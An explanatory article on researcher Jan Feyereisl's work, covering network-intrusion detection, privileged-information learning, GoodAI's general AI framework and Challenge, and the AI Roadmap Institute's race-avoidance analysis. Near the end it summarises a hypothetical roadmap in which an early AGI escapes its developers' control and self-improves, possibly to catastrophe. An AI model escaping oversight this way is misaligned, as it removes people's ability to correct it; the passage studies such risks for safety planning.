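# Jan Feyereisl: from machine learning research to GoodAI and the AI Roadmap Institute

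## Who Jan Feyereisl is, and the research before GoodAI

Jan Feyereisl is a machine learning researcher with a PhD in computer science from the University of Nottingham. After research fellowships, a post at Samsung and a venture into quantitative investment, he joined GoodAI, a Prague company that works on general AI, as a senior research scientist. He also became Executive Director of the AI Roadmap Institute, which GoodAI launched. His earlier papers deal with narrower questions, mainly how to detect an attacker probing a computer network and how a program can benefit from data available only during training.

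General AI, or AGI, means a machine that can learn and perform the full range of intellectual tasks that people can. Machine learning is the study of programs that improve from data instead of following hand-written rules. In supervised learning, the program receives examples with their correct answers, or labels (such as emails marked as spam or not spam), and learns a mapping from examples to labels that should also work on new examples. Unsupervised learning means finding structure, such as groups, in data without labels. Feyereisl and Aickelin (2013) point out in *Privileged Information for Data Clustering* that this task is hard even to define formally, because there is nothing to check a result against.

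Jan Feyereisl's public biographies give few details of his career before GoodAI, and his papers are a better guide to what he was doing. Machine Learning Meetup Brno's *GoodAI*, the notice for a talk by Feyereisl, lists research fellowships at universities in the United Kingdom and South Korea, work at Samsung's global research headquarters, and an investment management firm that he co-founded. He was a senior research engineer at Samsung, and Chief Scientist and CTO of the firm, which invested using mathematical models. The biographies omit the dates of all this work, the names of the firm and the universities where he held fellowships, and the title of his thesis.

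### Self-organising maps and an immune-inspired rival

At Nottingham, Feyereisl worked on the self-organising map, an unsupervised method that Teuvo Kohonen devised in 1981. It lays out data with many measurements per item on a flat grid, so that similar items land close together. Feyereisl and Aickelin (2016), in *Self-Organising Maps in Computer Security*, trace the idea to the brain, where the area for sensations from the leg lies next to the area for the sole of the foot. (The chapter's date is 2016, but both authors give Nottingham addresses, so they probably wrote it some years earlier.) The method runs as follows:

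1. Set up a grid of nodes and give each node $i$ a list of random numbers $w_i$, one for each measurement in the data.
2. Draw a data item $x$ at random and find the node $c$ whose numbers lie closest to it, $c = \arg\min_i \|x - w_i\|$.
3. Pull that winning node towards the item, and pull its neighbours on the grid too, more weakly the farther away they are. Each node covers a fraction $h$ of its distance to the item, so its new numbers are $(1-h)\,w_i + h\,x$.
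4. Repeat with new items. Kohonen's advice was at least 500 steps for every node on the map.

The strength of the pull is $h = \alpha\, e^{-d^2/2\sigma^2}$ with $d = \|r_c - r_i\|$, where $r_c$ and $r_i$ are positions on the grid, $\alpha$ is the learning rate and $\sigma$ sets how far the pull reaches. Both $\alpha$ and $\sigma$ shrink over time. Suppose the winning node holds 0.2 for some measurement and the item has 0.8. A learning rate of 0.9 moves the node to 0.74, while a late rate of 0.02 moves it only to 0.212. The large early steps give the map its rough layout, and the small later steps refine it. To detect anomalies, one trains the map on normal behaviour and then measures how far each new item lies from its nearest node.

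*The DCA* (Greensmith, Feyereisl and Aickelin, 2010) compared the map with the dendritic cell algorithm, the subject of Julie Greensmith's 2007 Nottingham thesis. Dendritic cells collect fragments of protein (antigens) in the body's tissue and present them to the rest of the immune system as dangerous or safe, depending on signs of damage nearby. The algorithm uses 100 artificial cells to classify computer programs in a similar way. Whenever a program makes a request to the operating system, the program's ID number becomes an antigen. Seven readings of the computer's behaviour serve as signals. For instance, error messages from unreachable addresses count heavily as evidence of an attack, and steady traffic counts as evidence of safety. Each cell adds up weighted signals until it reaches its own randomly set threshold, then labels all the antigens it has collected as dangerous (1) or safe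 (0). A program's score is the fraction of its antigens labelled 1.

The security task was to detect a port scan, in which an intruder or a disloyal insider sends connection requests to many machines to learn which services respond. The team used a SYN scan, which breaks off each connection before it is complete and so stays out of the system logs. Both algorithms worked on recordings from the scanning computer and had to identify the program running the scan. Each of the two recordings lasted 7,000 seconds and included a scan of 254 addresses. In one, the monitored session was otherwise quiet; in the other, a user was also browsing with Firefox, downloading files and chatting. The team had trained the ten-by-ten map on ten sessions of ordinary use, each about an hour long. A program's score on the map was the share of its items that lay beyond a set distance from the nearest node.

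Both methods gave the scan high scores when it began, and both wrongly raised Firefox's score while the scan was under way. Averaging over long segments nearly hid the scan. In the first long segment of the busy recording, the dendritic cell algorithm scored the scan at 0.16 and Firefox at 0.05, while the map scored them at 0.078 and 0.028. The abstract describes the two systems as comparable, but Greensmith and colleagues found a significant difference at their 99% level for the scan (p = 0.002), and a follow-up test favoured the dendritic cell algorithm. The difference for Firefox was not significant at that level (p = 0.02). A simple clustering of the signals alone split the data 52 to 48, which made it useless for the purpose.

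This is modest evidence for the immune-inspired method. The tests rank scores that the two systems compute differently, which shows less than counting correct alarms would, and they cover only two recordings of one kind of scan. The dendritic cell algorithm also used weights that experts had chosen, while the map treated every signal alike. Greensmith and colleagues suggest those weights as a possible reason for the algorithm's lead.

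### Privileged information, with and without labels

Feyereisl's other line of work builds on an idea from Vladimir Vapnik, a co-inventor of the support vector machine. Vapnik thought machine learning lacked a teacher who comments on the examples as well as marking the answers. Such comments are privileged information, meaning extra data about the examples that is available during training but not when the system is used. For example, a program learning to recognise cancer in biopsy images could have pathologists' written reports during training, but would later have to judge new images without them.

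A support vector machine separates two classes with a boundary that leaves as wide a margin as possible. Each training example gets some "slack" $\xi_i$, the amount by which it may violate the margin. Vapnik's extended version, SVM+, estimates the slack from the privileged data $x_i^*$, as $\xi_i = \langle w^*, x_i^* \rangle + b^*$, so the teacher's comments help show which examples are hard. Slack is used only during training, so the finished classifier doesn't need the comments. If the teacher could supply the true slack values, the bound on the error would shrink in proportion to $1/n$ instead of $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of examples. Ignoring constants, 100 examples could then give the same bound that would otherwise require 10,000.

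Feyereisl and Aickelin took this idea into clustering, the unsupervised task of sorting data into groups. SVM+ does not carry over, because without labels nobody knows which items are on the wrong side of a boundary. One can add the extra data as more columns, but then its influence depends on its scale. Suppose four patients have two test results each: (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). K-means, a standard clustering method, places two centres, assigns each patient to the nearer one, moves each centre to the average of its patients and repeats, which reduces the total squared distance between patients and their centres. It can split these patients by the first result or by the second, and the total is 1 either way. Now suppose a doctor grades each patient 0 where the second result is 0 and 0.5 where it is 1. With the grade as a third column, splitting by the second result still gives a total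 of 1, but splitting by the first gives 1.25. If the grades were 0 and 0.05, the totals would be 1 and 1.0025, which are almost equal, even though the grades divide the patients in the same way.

The paper's simpler method, aRi-MAX, avoids the problem of scale. It clusters the ordinary data many times and the privileged data many times, then keeps the ordinary clustering that agrees best with a privileged one. With the four patients, it would choose the split by second result whatever the size of the grades. Feyereisl and Aickelin tried it on an artificial dataset with a similar ambiguity, measuring agreement with the true groups on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is about what chance would give. Over 100 runs, K-means alone averaged 0.52, with a best result of 0.62. Appending extra columns to the data gave 0.51 when those columns separated the two groups by a small distance, and 0.97 when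 the distance was larger. aRi-MAX scored 0.62 every time in both cases. It made K-means reliable but could not improve on its best result, and appending the columns worked much better when they separated the groups well.

P-Dot, the more ambitious method, also corrects the grouping:

- It picks the pair of clusterings, one ordinary and one privileged, that share the most information.
- For each item on which they disagree, it projects the item onto the line between the two cluster centres and compares the distances to each. An item close to its own centre counts as securely placed.
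- Where the privileged clustering places the item more securely, P-Dot switches the item's group.
- It writes the corrected groups into new columns, appends them to the ordinary data and clusters once more.

With noisy privileged data, P-Dot averaged 0.85 for the small separation and 0.95 for the large one. The next-best method on the harder set was expectation maximisation, which fits bell-shaped clouds to the data and scored 0.80 using the appended columns. The paper's claim that appending does harm is less well supported. Appending the noisy columns lowers the K-means score from 0.52 to 0.48 in the text but raises it from 0.47 to 0.54 in the summary table.

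The real-world test used 100 handwritten digits, fifty 5s and fifty 8s, for which Vapnik's group had commissioned poetic descriptions. One begins "A two-part contradictory creature." Keywords such as "upright" and "gaps" were used to turn each description into 21 numbers. On small ten-by-ten-pixel images, P-Dot beat K-means by 5 percentage points and K-means with the descriptions appended by 11. On larger images the gains were 1 and 6 points. P-Dot's score was still low, about 0.19 on the small images. After a standard reduction of the data to their main dimensions, expectation maximisation clearly beat P-Dot, scoring almost 0.50 on the large images. Unlike in Vapnik's setting, the clustering methods have the extra data for every item they sort, so the experiments do not show whether a learned rule keeps its advantage once the extra data are gone.

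### Finding birds in photographs

Feyereisl, Kwak and colleagues (2014) presented that harder test in *Object Localization based on Structural SVM using Privileged Information*, a paper at NIPS, a leading machine learning conference, in Montreal in December 2014. They give their address as POSTECH, a university in Pohang, South Korea, probably the Korean university of Feyereisl's fellowship. The task was to draw a box around a bird in a photograph. The standard tool is a structural support vector machine, which scores every possible box and returns the one with the highest score.

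Feyereisl and colleagues trained two such models together, one on the photographs and the other on the privileged information, which was 312 hand-marked attributes of each bird and an outline separating it from the background. A penalty in training pushed the photograph model to make errors no larger than those of the privileged model. The program alternated between the models, searching for the worst offending box in one while holding the other fixed, until both settled. It used only the photograph model for new pictures.

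The share of test pictures in which the predicted box overlapped the true one by more than half was as follows:

| Training images | Standard method | With privileged information |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 25.9% | 32.6% |
| 70 | 37.3% | 42.4% |
| 140 | 34.3% | 41.5% |
| 280 | 39.8% | 43.3% |
| 1,000 | 46.2% | 48.1% |

The new method scored higher every time, though by only 1.9 points with 1,000 images. Feyereisl and colleagues recommend it for cases where examples are few or labelling is expensive. In the reviews published by NeurIPS, as the conference is now called, one reviewer described the method as "a fairly direct generalization" of Vapnik's framework with good gains in accuracy. The comparison was not quite even, because the new method had three settings to tune, over a grid of 64 combinations, while the standard one had a single setting with four values.

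### Later evidence on privileged information

Later critics also worried about gains that fade as data grow. In *Rethinking Knowledge Transfer in Learning Using Privileged Information*, Provodin, Katsimerou and colleagues (2024) reran experiments in which a "teacher" model with privileged data passes its graded predictions to a "student" without them. In one simulation with 200 examples, the student reached 95% accuracy, against 87% for a model trained without a teacher. With 2,000 examples, both reached 95%. In an experiment on digits, the advantage disappeared once all the models had trained long enough. Another method, TRAM, shares part of a neural network between a branch with privileged data and a branch without. It did just as well when the researchers replaced the privileged data with zeros.

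Neither method improved results on four real datasets. The extra data were informative, because on online shopping records a model that kept them at test time scored 73, while a plain model scored 63. The student and TRAM both stayed at about 63. Provodin and colleagues also cite a 2014 paper by Serra-Toro, Traver and Pla that raised doubts about SVM+ itself, using random numbers as the privileged information. The bird experiments lack this random-number control, so some of the gain may have come from the new training procedure and its extra tuning.

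Other work has narrowed down when the idea might succeed. *On the Capacity Limits of Privileged ERM* (2023) examines a method that minimises the errors on both kinds of data together. It finds that worst-case guarantees require the privileged side to be simple, which counts against using rich extra data such as high-resolution images. In *When does Privileged Information Explain Away Label Noise?*, Ortiz-Jimenez, Collier and colleagues (2023) found that privileged data can help when some labels are wrong. A network can memorise the bad labels through the privileged data and learn its real features from the good ones, though the same shortcut can also stop it from learning those features. For language models, *PG-SFT* (2026) lists several recent analyses in which privileged teachers biased the student's solutions or suppressed its self-correction.

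In *Quantifying the Value of Privileged Information Using a PAC-Bayesian Approach*, Bokov, Schmitt and colleagues (2026) distinguish how much the extra data could help a learner that always had them from how much of that benefit remains once they are taken away. The shopping result shows that the two can differ. Their measure of the potential benefit weighs the drop in training error against a penalty for a more complex model. It tracked the real gains in a classification task and in an unsupervised task, the kind of learning Feyereisl and Aickelin had explored.

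The most favourable recent result comes from Ding and Akoglu's *Toward Privileged Foundation Models* (2026), which studies large models for tables of data. Such models train on synthetic tables, so a teacher can supply exact details of how each one was generated. In a trial on spotting outliers, Ding and Akoglu supplied summary statistics, then the true parameters behind each group of points, then the parameters behind each single point. With each step, training became faster and the final error fell. In the basic trial, the model still had the two richer kinds of information at test time, but a version that learned to reconstruct the group parameters from the ordinary data did about as well.

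## General AI at GoodAI and the founding of the AI Roadmap Institute

Marek Rosa, the founder of GoodAI, made his money in computer games. His Prague studio, Keen Software House, had sold more than two million copies of its best-known game, Space Engineers, by early 2017. Rosa put $10 million of his own money into a new company to try to build human-level AI. Work began in January 2014, and he announced the company in July 2015. In an interview with AI Business, *Marek Rosa and GoodAI* (2016), Rosa said the money let the team do basic research without having to release a product within a year or two. The interview puts the team at 30 researchers, while Rosa (2017), in *First round of General AI Challenge just launched*, gives 20. In the 2017 article, he describes the company's mission as developing general AI "as fast as possible" in order "to help humanity and understand the universe".

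It is unclear when Feyereisl joined GoodAI. *GoodAI is heading to North America* (Rosa, 2015) lists a senior researcher called Honza, the usual Czech short form of Jan, among the colleagues going with Rosa to that year's NIPS conference. It gives no surname, so this may or may not be Feyereisl. *Consolidating the Search for General AI*, a position paper by Rosa and Feyereisl for a workshop at NIPS 2016, gives GoodAI as the address for both. Its references record visits to GoodAI's web pages on 8 October 2016, which is the earliest secure date for Feyereisl at the company.

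### Intelligence as a search

The following month, GoodAI published the ideas behind its research in *A Framework for Searching for General Artificial Intelligence*, which Rosa and Feyereisl wrote with GoodAI's staff (2016). They treat most problems as searches through many possible solutions, only some of which work. They define intelligence as the ability to acquire skills that narrow this search, vary it and steer it towards promising areas. A skill is any assumption or shortcut that helps in this way, such as detecting an edge in a picture or understanding language.

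Gradual learning means acquiring skills in an order that lets each new skill reuse earlier ones. In guided learning, a teacher chooses what to learn next. The framework's sources for guided learning include Vapnik's work on privileged information, an idea Feyereisl had earlier applied to clustering and to finding birds in photographs.

Rosa and Feyereisl give the example of a newborn child who has to learn to get to the airport. By trial and error she has almost no chance. But she can learn to crawl, then to walk, then to open doors, and use all of these skills to make the trip. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the trip takes six correct choices in a row, each from ten options. If the child finds out only at the end whether she has succeeded, she may have to try all $10^6$ (one million) sequences. If a parent confirms the first three choices before she tries the rest, she has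 to try at most $10^3 + 10^3 = 2{,}000$. She can also reuse the first three choices on any other trip that starts the same way.

Rosa and Feyereisl also claim a safety benefit for the framework. A system with a stock of familiar skills will probably use them when given a goal, so it is less likely to invent a harmful strategy. In their example, a child will walk to the airport because learning to fly would be much harder. In a critique of their own approach, they note that flying might be the better way to travel, and that a child who always walks would never discover this. A bias toward familiar skills saves effort but can therefore hide better solutions. They want more control over such biases but have no method for it.

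The definition of a skill is also very loose, as Rosa and Feyereisl admit. It covers heuristics, behaviours, algorithms and tricks, and it is hard to think of a successful system that does not use skills in this sense. The framework was a first version, and they planned to add the mathematics later.

### How a failed task becomes a milestone

GoodAI released a research roadmap alongside the framework, with Feyereisl as one of its seven named authors. It is a partly ordered list of skills, in which some must come before others. Programmers would build in a few of these (the "intrinsic" skills), and a curriculum would teach the rest. Milestones come from failures:

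1. Researchers define the tasks that the agent should be able to complete.
2. They find the tasks that it fails.
3. They turn each failure into a research problem, which becomes a milestone on the roadmap.
4. They solve the problem by changing the agent's design, so that it can do the task or learn to do it, or by changing the curriculum.

If an agent recognises doors but cannot get through them, its programmers could write a routine for opening doors, make the agent better at learning movements in general, or add earlier lessons on turning handles.

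On this view, some problems that most researchers consider solved are still open. By 2016, computers had been beating the best human chess players for years, but with programs that engineers had built for chess. Rosa and Feyereisl consider chess and checkers open until a system can learn them by building on simpler skills it already has.

This makes the roadmap harder to share. In *GoodAI Framework + R&D Roadmap Now Available for Public Review*, Rosa (2016) hoped to distribute the open problems among outside researchers and hobbyists. But solving a milestone gradually requires a system that already has the earlier skills, and Rosa and Feyereisl concede in the framework's critique that GoodAI might have to give outsiders its own AI. They also say nothing yet guarantees that the AI would go on behaving as expected in the later stages, when it is supposed to learn mostly from feedback in ordinary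 language, with little need for a built-in error signal.

### The first round of the General AI Challenge

The position paper also proposed a competition with a multimillion-dollar prize for an agent that could learn gradually. Rosa launched the General AI Challenge on 15 February 2017 with a planned $5 million in prizes over several years. The first round was a six-month "warm-up" with $50,000 in prizes, $30,000 for the best-performing agents and $20,000 for the best ideas.

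*General AI Challenge Round One* (Feyereisl, Nikl and colleagues, 2017) formally described the round in August 2017, the month entries were due. Feyereisl is the first of five authors, all at GoodAI. They credit the software to Martin Poliak and four others, and the original specifications to Rosa. Feyereisl's documented part in the round is therefore this paper and the theory in it.

An agent in the Challenge exchanged single characters with a program and received a reward of 1, 0 or −1. It got no signal when one task ended and another began. In the simplest task, the program picked a character at random at the start, and the agent had to work out that this was always the right reply. These "micro-tasks" prepared it for "mini-tasks", such as deciding whether a string of characters followed a simple grammar. By default, the General AI Challenge code required ten correct answers in a row.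 Once the agent had seen enough to know the rule, it had 50 questions to achieve this. After that it got some extra time to learn, but the attempt no longer counted. It had to succeed on several versions of a task before moving on.

Feyereisl and colleagues define gradual learning by counting steps. Let $\rho(\alpha, T)$ be the number of steps that agent $\alpha$ takes to complete task $T$, and let $\alpha_{12}$ be the same agent after it has learned tasks 1 and 2. The agent shows gradual learning on task 3 if

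$$\rho(\alpha_{12}, T_3) < \rho(\alpha, T_3).$$

An agent that needs 10,000 steps from scratch but 4,000 after the first two tasks would meet this condition. Feyereisl and colleagues accept that this is evidence of gradual learning but not proof. For instance, the agent might only have learned what the rewards mean.

A second condition deals with catastrophic forgetting, in which a system loses an old skill while learning a new one. After learning task 3, the agent must still be able to complete task 2 in at most $c$ times as many steps as before. If it used to take 500 steps and $c$ is 2, it may now take up to 1,000. But the paper defines $c$ only as "some constant of the agent", and without a fixed value the condition rules out very little.

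The paper also tries to fill an acknowledged gap in the framework, the lack of a measure of how complex a task is. The measure it uses comes from computational mechanics, a branch of physics that studies how natural processes store and handle information. A "causal state" is the set of all past exchanges that lead to the same expectations about what comes next. The complexity of the task is the entropy of these states, $-\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$, where $p_i$ is the long-run probability of being in state $i$. A task with four equally likely states scores 2 bits, and one with eight scores 3. Because the probabilities depend on what the agent does, the paper suggests taking the highest score over all possible inputs from the agent as an upper bound.

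Feyereisl and colleagues drew the states for several tasks but left the calculations for later, so the measure did not affect the order of the tasks that entrants faced. According to the Machine Learning Meetup Brno notice, the event would cover more of this kind of theory, which came from the intersection of machine learning and complexity science and which most of the AI community had ignored.

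More than 500 people from 56 countries registered for the round, according to Rosa's *Results and Evaluation for Gradual Learning Round of the General AI Challenge* (2017), but GoodAI received just 13 entries. GoodAI's *Gradual learning* says that eight of them included an agent, which GoodAI ran on a secret set of tasks. No agent finished the set. The best completed almost 25% of the tasks, and some spent their full 24 hours on the first one. The jury, which included researchers from Facebook, NVIDIA and two universities, chose no winner. It split a $7,000 prize between four finalists: Dan Barry, a former NASA astronaut; Andrés del Campo Novales, a software engineer; Andreas Ipp, a physicist; and Susumu Katayama, an AI researcher. Ipp received the most points and also won a graphics card.

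The programmer Frank Buss had predicted in March that nobody would solve all the tasks. In comments below Rosa's launch announcement, he admitted failing the simplest task by hand before looking at the code. He argued that a learner could not pick up basic concepts from such sparse rewards and would do better with examples and a chance to ask questions. Poliak replied that GoodAI had tried the tasks on people, and that some had not got past the first few but somebody had solved every task.

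That reply does not quite cover the final test. GoodAI added a "scrambler" to the secret tasks to favour general solutions, which also made the tasks significantly harder. It ran the agents with and without the scrambler, but had tested people only without it. GoodAI also concluded that its 256-character interface had caused needless technical trouble and that some early tasks had moved on too quickly. A good gradual learner could have failed for any of these reasons, so the result is weak evidence against gradual learning, though it does show that the entrants were far from a working version. GoodAI planned to return to gradual learning in 2018, but its *Round results* covers only this round and a second one, on the AI race.

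### From proposal to Institute

In July 2016, Rosa told AI Business that he wanted to found the AI Roadmap Institute within two or three months. In a conference abstract from the same year, which he wrote alone, he described it as a new initiative. A longer case for the Institute followed in the position paper and the framework, both of which Feyereisl co-wrote. GoodAI's *Events* dates the founding to 8 December 2016, when the team presented the Institute at the NIPS workshop in Barcelona.

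Research groups describe their plans in their own terms, which makes it hard to tell where two plans agree. The Institute was meant to address this by collecting roadmaps, translating them into a common vocabulary and comparing them. Its main product would be a visual summary, clear enough for non-specialists, of where the roadmaps branch or converge and which steps still need research. GoodAI's *AI Roadmap Institute* divides roadmaps into those about how to reach general AI and those about safety and the years after general AI arrives.

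Rosa and Feyereisl included a short sample of this work in the position paper, comparing GoodAI's School for AI with CommAI-env, a training environment from Facebook. Both teach an agent through a series of increasingly complex tasks. School for AI places the agent in a simple visual world, while an agent in CommAI-env receives only messages from a teacher. Rosa and Feyereisl call the two complementary, because nobody yet knew how much an agent has to see to understand language. But they suspect that relying on language will make it harder to compare tasks and measure their complexity. Pictures offer a natural progression from simple patterns to complicated ones.

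Two months after presenting this argument, GoodAI built the Challenge on CommAI-env. Rosa explained that text made it easier for people to see how one task builds on another, which would be much harder to spot in a noisier setting such as a computer game. This is nearly the opposite of what the sample had suggested. The choice makes sense for a warm-up round, since the problem raised in the paper concerned later stages. Still, GoodAI was comparing its own product with another group's in the sample, and its choice soon afterwards went against the sample's main criticism.

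### Who ran it, and what it published

GoodAI's *Team* lists seven people at the Institute. Rosa is its founder and Feyereisl is its Executive Director. The others are Poliak and Simon Andersson, both senior research scientists; Olga Afanasjeva, GoodAI's chief operating officer; Marek Hvarda, a strategy adviser; and Will Millership, who handled public relations. The five outside collaborators and advisers were José Hernández-Orallo of the Universitat Politècnica de València, Julian Togelius and Brenden Lake of New York University, Ryota Kanai of the company Araya, and Roman Yampolskiy of the University of Louisville.

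Its events in 2017 were:

- **7 March, Tokyo:** a workshop with Araya on theories of consciousness and the path to general AI.
- **20 April, Prague:** a workshop at the ML Prague conference to introduce the Institute's first results.
- **10 May, Berlin:** a session at the Rise of AI conference on how to reach general AI fast.
- **28 May, Prague:** a workshop at GoodAI's offices on avoiding an AI race.

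Feyereisl helped to write the Institute's founding proposal and then ran the Institute, but calling him its co-founder would go further than GoodAI does. The sources use the word "founding" in different ways. In the position paper, he and Rosa write that "we are founding" the Institute, and Rosa told Red Herring, a technology magazine, that "we have founded" it at GoodAI. The team page credits "Marek Rosa and the team behind GoodAI" but gives the title of founder to Rosa alone. The idea was probably Rosa's, since he had announced the plan before any dated paper with Feyereisl. The date of Feyereisl's appointment is unknown, but he probably held the post by some time in 2017, because the Brno notice gives him the title and calls the Challenge "recently launched".

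The Institute was not organisationally independent or impartial, although the framework calls it "independent" and a step towards an "impartial" research organisation. All seven members of its team worked for GoodAI, whose chief executive had founded the Institute, and Rosa listed it among GoodAI's areas of work. The common vocabulary was also to come from GoodAI's framework, so other groups would have had their plans translated into GoodAI's terms. Rosa and Feyereisl did say that the Institute should look for the best way to represent roadmaps, and that their framework was one option among many. The outside advisers could have offered some check, but nothing indicates that they had a say in the Institute's decisions.

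Its publications also fell short of the plan. Under the framework, the Institute was to produce a first comparison of roadmaps in the first quarter of 2017, with more roadmaps to follow. None of the three publications listed in GoodAI's *Proposals*, the Institute's publication list, compares different groups' research plans. The Prague workshop in April may have included such a comparison; otherwise, the closest is the short sample in the position paper. *Unsolved Problems in AI* (Andersson, 2017) gives an overview of the field's open questions, which was part of the Institute's purpose, but it is not on the list.

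One of the three is a guest post by Hernández-Orallo on the nature of intelligence, dated February 2017 on GoodAI's *Blog*. The other two are a report on the May workshop and GoodAI's *Roadmapping the AI race to help ensure safe development of AGI* (2018), which describes three imagined scenarios. Both concern the race to build general AI, a subject the position paper had not mentioned.

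## The 2017 work on avoiding a race to general AI

In late May 2017, Feyereisl and Olga Afanasjeva, GoodAI's chief operating officer, met four others at GoodAI's Prague office to discuss how to stop the search for general AI from becoming a race. The four were Marek Havrda and Martin Poliak, also on the AI Roadmap Institute's team; Martin Holec of Masaryk University in Brno; and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, a Cambridge group that studies threats to humanity's survival. All six signed the resulting blog post, *Avoiding the Precipice* (Afanasjeva, Feyereisl and colleagues, 2017), and there is no record of which parts are Feyereisl's.

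The workshop is dated 29 May in the post but 28 May in GoodAI's list of events. GoodAI's site has two dates for the post itself, 6 September and 2 November 2017. The earlier one is probably right, since Rosa announced the post in September.

### Why being first might cost safety

Afanasjeva and colleagues expect the capabilities of the first general AI to grow exponentially, which would make it very hard for anyone else to catch up. Developers who believe this have a strong reason to hurry. Because safety work is "lengthy and tedious", they may neglect it, and the first general AI could then be a powerful system that nobody has made safe.

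Afanasjeva and colleagues write that the first-mover advantage "will be decisive", but only that "there is a chance" of safety losing its priority. The advantage depends on exponential growth, for which they give no evidence. Their concern about safety is easier to believe, since ordinary commercial pressure is enough to cause neglect. In Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, warns that the rapid development of general AI is already leading to cut corners.

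There is also a puzzle in the argument. Afanasjeva and colleagues think any sensible developer would want to avoid harming humanity, so why would such a developer take the risk? They cite a mathematical model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, a technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. It works like this:

- Each of $n$ teams has a capability $c$, drawn at random between 0 and $\mu$. It chooses a level of safety $s$, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (full precautions).
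- The team with the highest $c - s$ builds the first AI, so precautions slow a team down.
- The winner's AI works safely with probability $s$. Otherwise there is a disaster.
- Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at $1 - e$. The number $e$ measures enmity. When $e = 1$, losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues look for the point at which no team would gain by changing its safety level alone. Suppose first that nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount $\varepsilon$, its chance of winning rises by $\varepsilon/\mu$. Winning is worth $se$ more than losing, so the expected gain is $\varepsilon se/\mu$. But the team would have won anyway in one case out of $n$, and in those cases it has added $\varepsilon$ to the risk of disaster, at an expected cost of $\varepsilon/n$.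 The gain and the cost balance at

$$s = \frac{\mu}{en},$$

or at full safety if this comes to more than 1.

With $\mu = 2$ and $e = 1$, two teams would both take full precautions. Five teams would each choose a safety level of 0.4, which means a 60% risk of disaster. Halving the enmity between the five would cut the risk to 20%. The teams may all fear a disaster, but they also fear losing to each other.

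Knowing more about rivals can increase the risk. Take two hostile teams ($e = 1$, $\mu = 2$) with capabilities of 1.5 and 1.3. If neither team knows these numbers, both take full precautions. If each knows only its own, it sets its safety level at half its capability, so the leader chooses 0.75 and the risk is 25%. If both numbers are public, the leader sees that its rival is only 0.2 behind. It then chooses a safety level of just 0.2, because with any more the rival could overtake it by dropping all precautions, and the risk rises to 80%.

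Public information is not always this harmful, because a team that knew it was far ahead could be careful without losing its lead. Averaged over all the capabilities that two such teams might have, the risk is zero when they know nothing, 33% when each knows its own capability and 42% when everything is public. Where enmity is low and capability matters little, public information can be safer than private information, but the danger is always lowest when the teams know nothing.

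Armstrong and colleagues use their model to explain why careful people might race if the prize is large enough. They assume that the first AI will be very powerful, so the model isn't evidence that the prize is that large.

### Drawing the race

At the workshop, the group drew roadmaps to make these dangers easier to discuss. Its first method was a timeline, read from top to bottom. Each stage is a "state of affairs", surrounded by the actors, actions and risk factors that influence it most. The example covers the period before anyone has general AI. The workshop focused mainly on this period because its participants wanted to prevent a race rather than repair the damage afterwards.

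The second method produces a branching map in which each point is a state of the world and each link is a decision by a company, a government or a rogue actor. Green, orange and red mark good, mixed and bad outcomes. The example map, which GoodAI had drawn before the workshop, begins when an imaginary company, C1, develops the first general AI.

GoodAI described C1's choices in its 2018 roadmap article, which is unsigned and so cannot be taken as Feyereisl's view. In one scenario, C1 finishes its system while others are still racing to build theirs. The company grows anxious, releases the system before making sure it is safe, and loses control of it. If the system then improves itself too fast for its developers, the result may be doomsday or a divided world in which some people merge with the AI and others do not. If it improves more slowly, it disrupts the economy and the affected groups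 push for action. C1 joins a safety consortium, which brings the system under control, and rebuilding it safely and in the open may then be possible.

The rescue therefore depends on how quickly the system improves itself, which nobody on the map controls. It also works only if growth is not exponential, but exponential growth was the reason for expecting a decisive first-mover advantage in 2017. If growth is exponential, which is the case that most worried Afanasjeva and colleagues, there is no remedy for C1's early release.

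GoodAI chose some of its scenarios because they were provocative (in one, C1 quietly leaves Earth to explore the universe) and gave no probabilities for any of them. The roadmap is useful for finding decisions that deserve attention, but of little use for predicting the future.

Timing was another difficulty. Afanasjeva and colleagues ask what a roadmap should look like if there is a 25% chance of general AI within 15 years and a 75% chance that it takes between 15 and 400 years. If one spreads each probability evenly over its period, general AI has about a 1.7% chance of arriving in any one of the first 15 years, and about a 0.2% chance in any later year. A plan for only the next 15 years would probably end too soon, while a plan for the next few centuries could leave people unprepared for an early arrival.

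Developers will also disagree about when general AI will arrive. One who thinks it is far away may underestimate the chance that a rogue actor will release an unsafe system. Repeated false alarms could have the same effect, since people may stop listening. Afanasjeva and colleagues therefore suggest starting with problems that matter on any timescale, such as understanding how an AI system reaches its decisions and keeping it free of bias. Developers could work on these together without agreeing on a date.

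### Building trust in small steps

The other proposals take the same approach. Rival companies would begin by cooperating where they give up little, such as training talent together or working with outside safety researchers, and build trust from there. Alliances would be open to newcomers, who could join gradually. Afanasjeva and colleagues also expect safety researchers to achieve more with working prototypes than with theoretical arguments alone.

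Their most original idea is an "AI safety helpline". Anyone could get free help from safety researchers without revealing who they were or what they were building, so a company could ask for advice without giving away its plans.

This fits the race model surprisingly well. If the advice halved the speed a team loses by taking precautions, the effect in the model would be the same as doubling $\mu$. For five hostile teams that know nothing about one another's capabilities, the risk of disaster would fall from 60% to 20%. Anonymity would also keep those capabilities hidden. However, the helpline would not reduce enmity, and nobody could check whether a caller had followed the advice. Afanasjeva and colleagues admit they still need an incentive strong enough to work on "even unknown actors".

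Their call for transparency is harder to reconcile with the model. They call transparency essential to solving the race problem, but also warn that some seemingly sensible forms of cooperation could make AI less safe, without saying which. In *Modelling and Influencing the AI Bidding War*, a research agenda that cites the Prague post, Han, Pereira and Lenaerts (2019) distinguish openness about safety methods from openness about source code or capabilities. The first is probably helpful. The second may intensify the competition, although it can also make it harder for a small group to keep the benefits to itself.

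Han and colleagues cite the post on the importance of timescales and the danger from rogue teams. They also note that Armstrong and colleagues do not let teams change their strategies over time or respond to rewards and penalties. In their own preliminary model, two teams advance towards general AI in rounds. A careful team moves one step per round, and a careless team moves faster. Some teams reciprocate by starting carefully and then copying what their rival did in the previous round.

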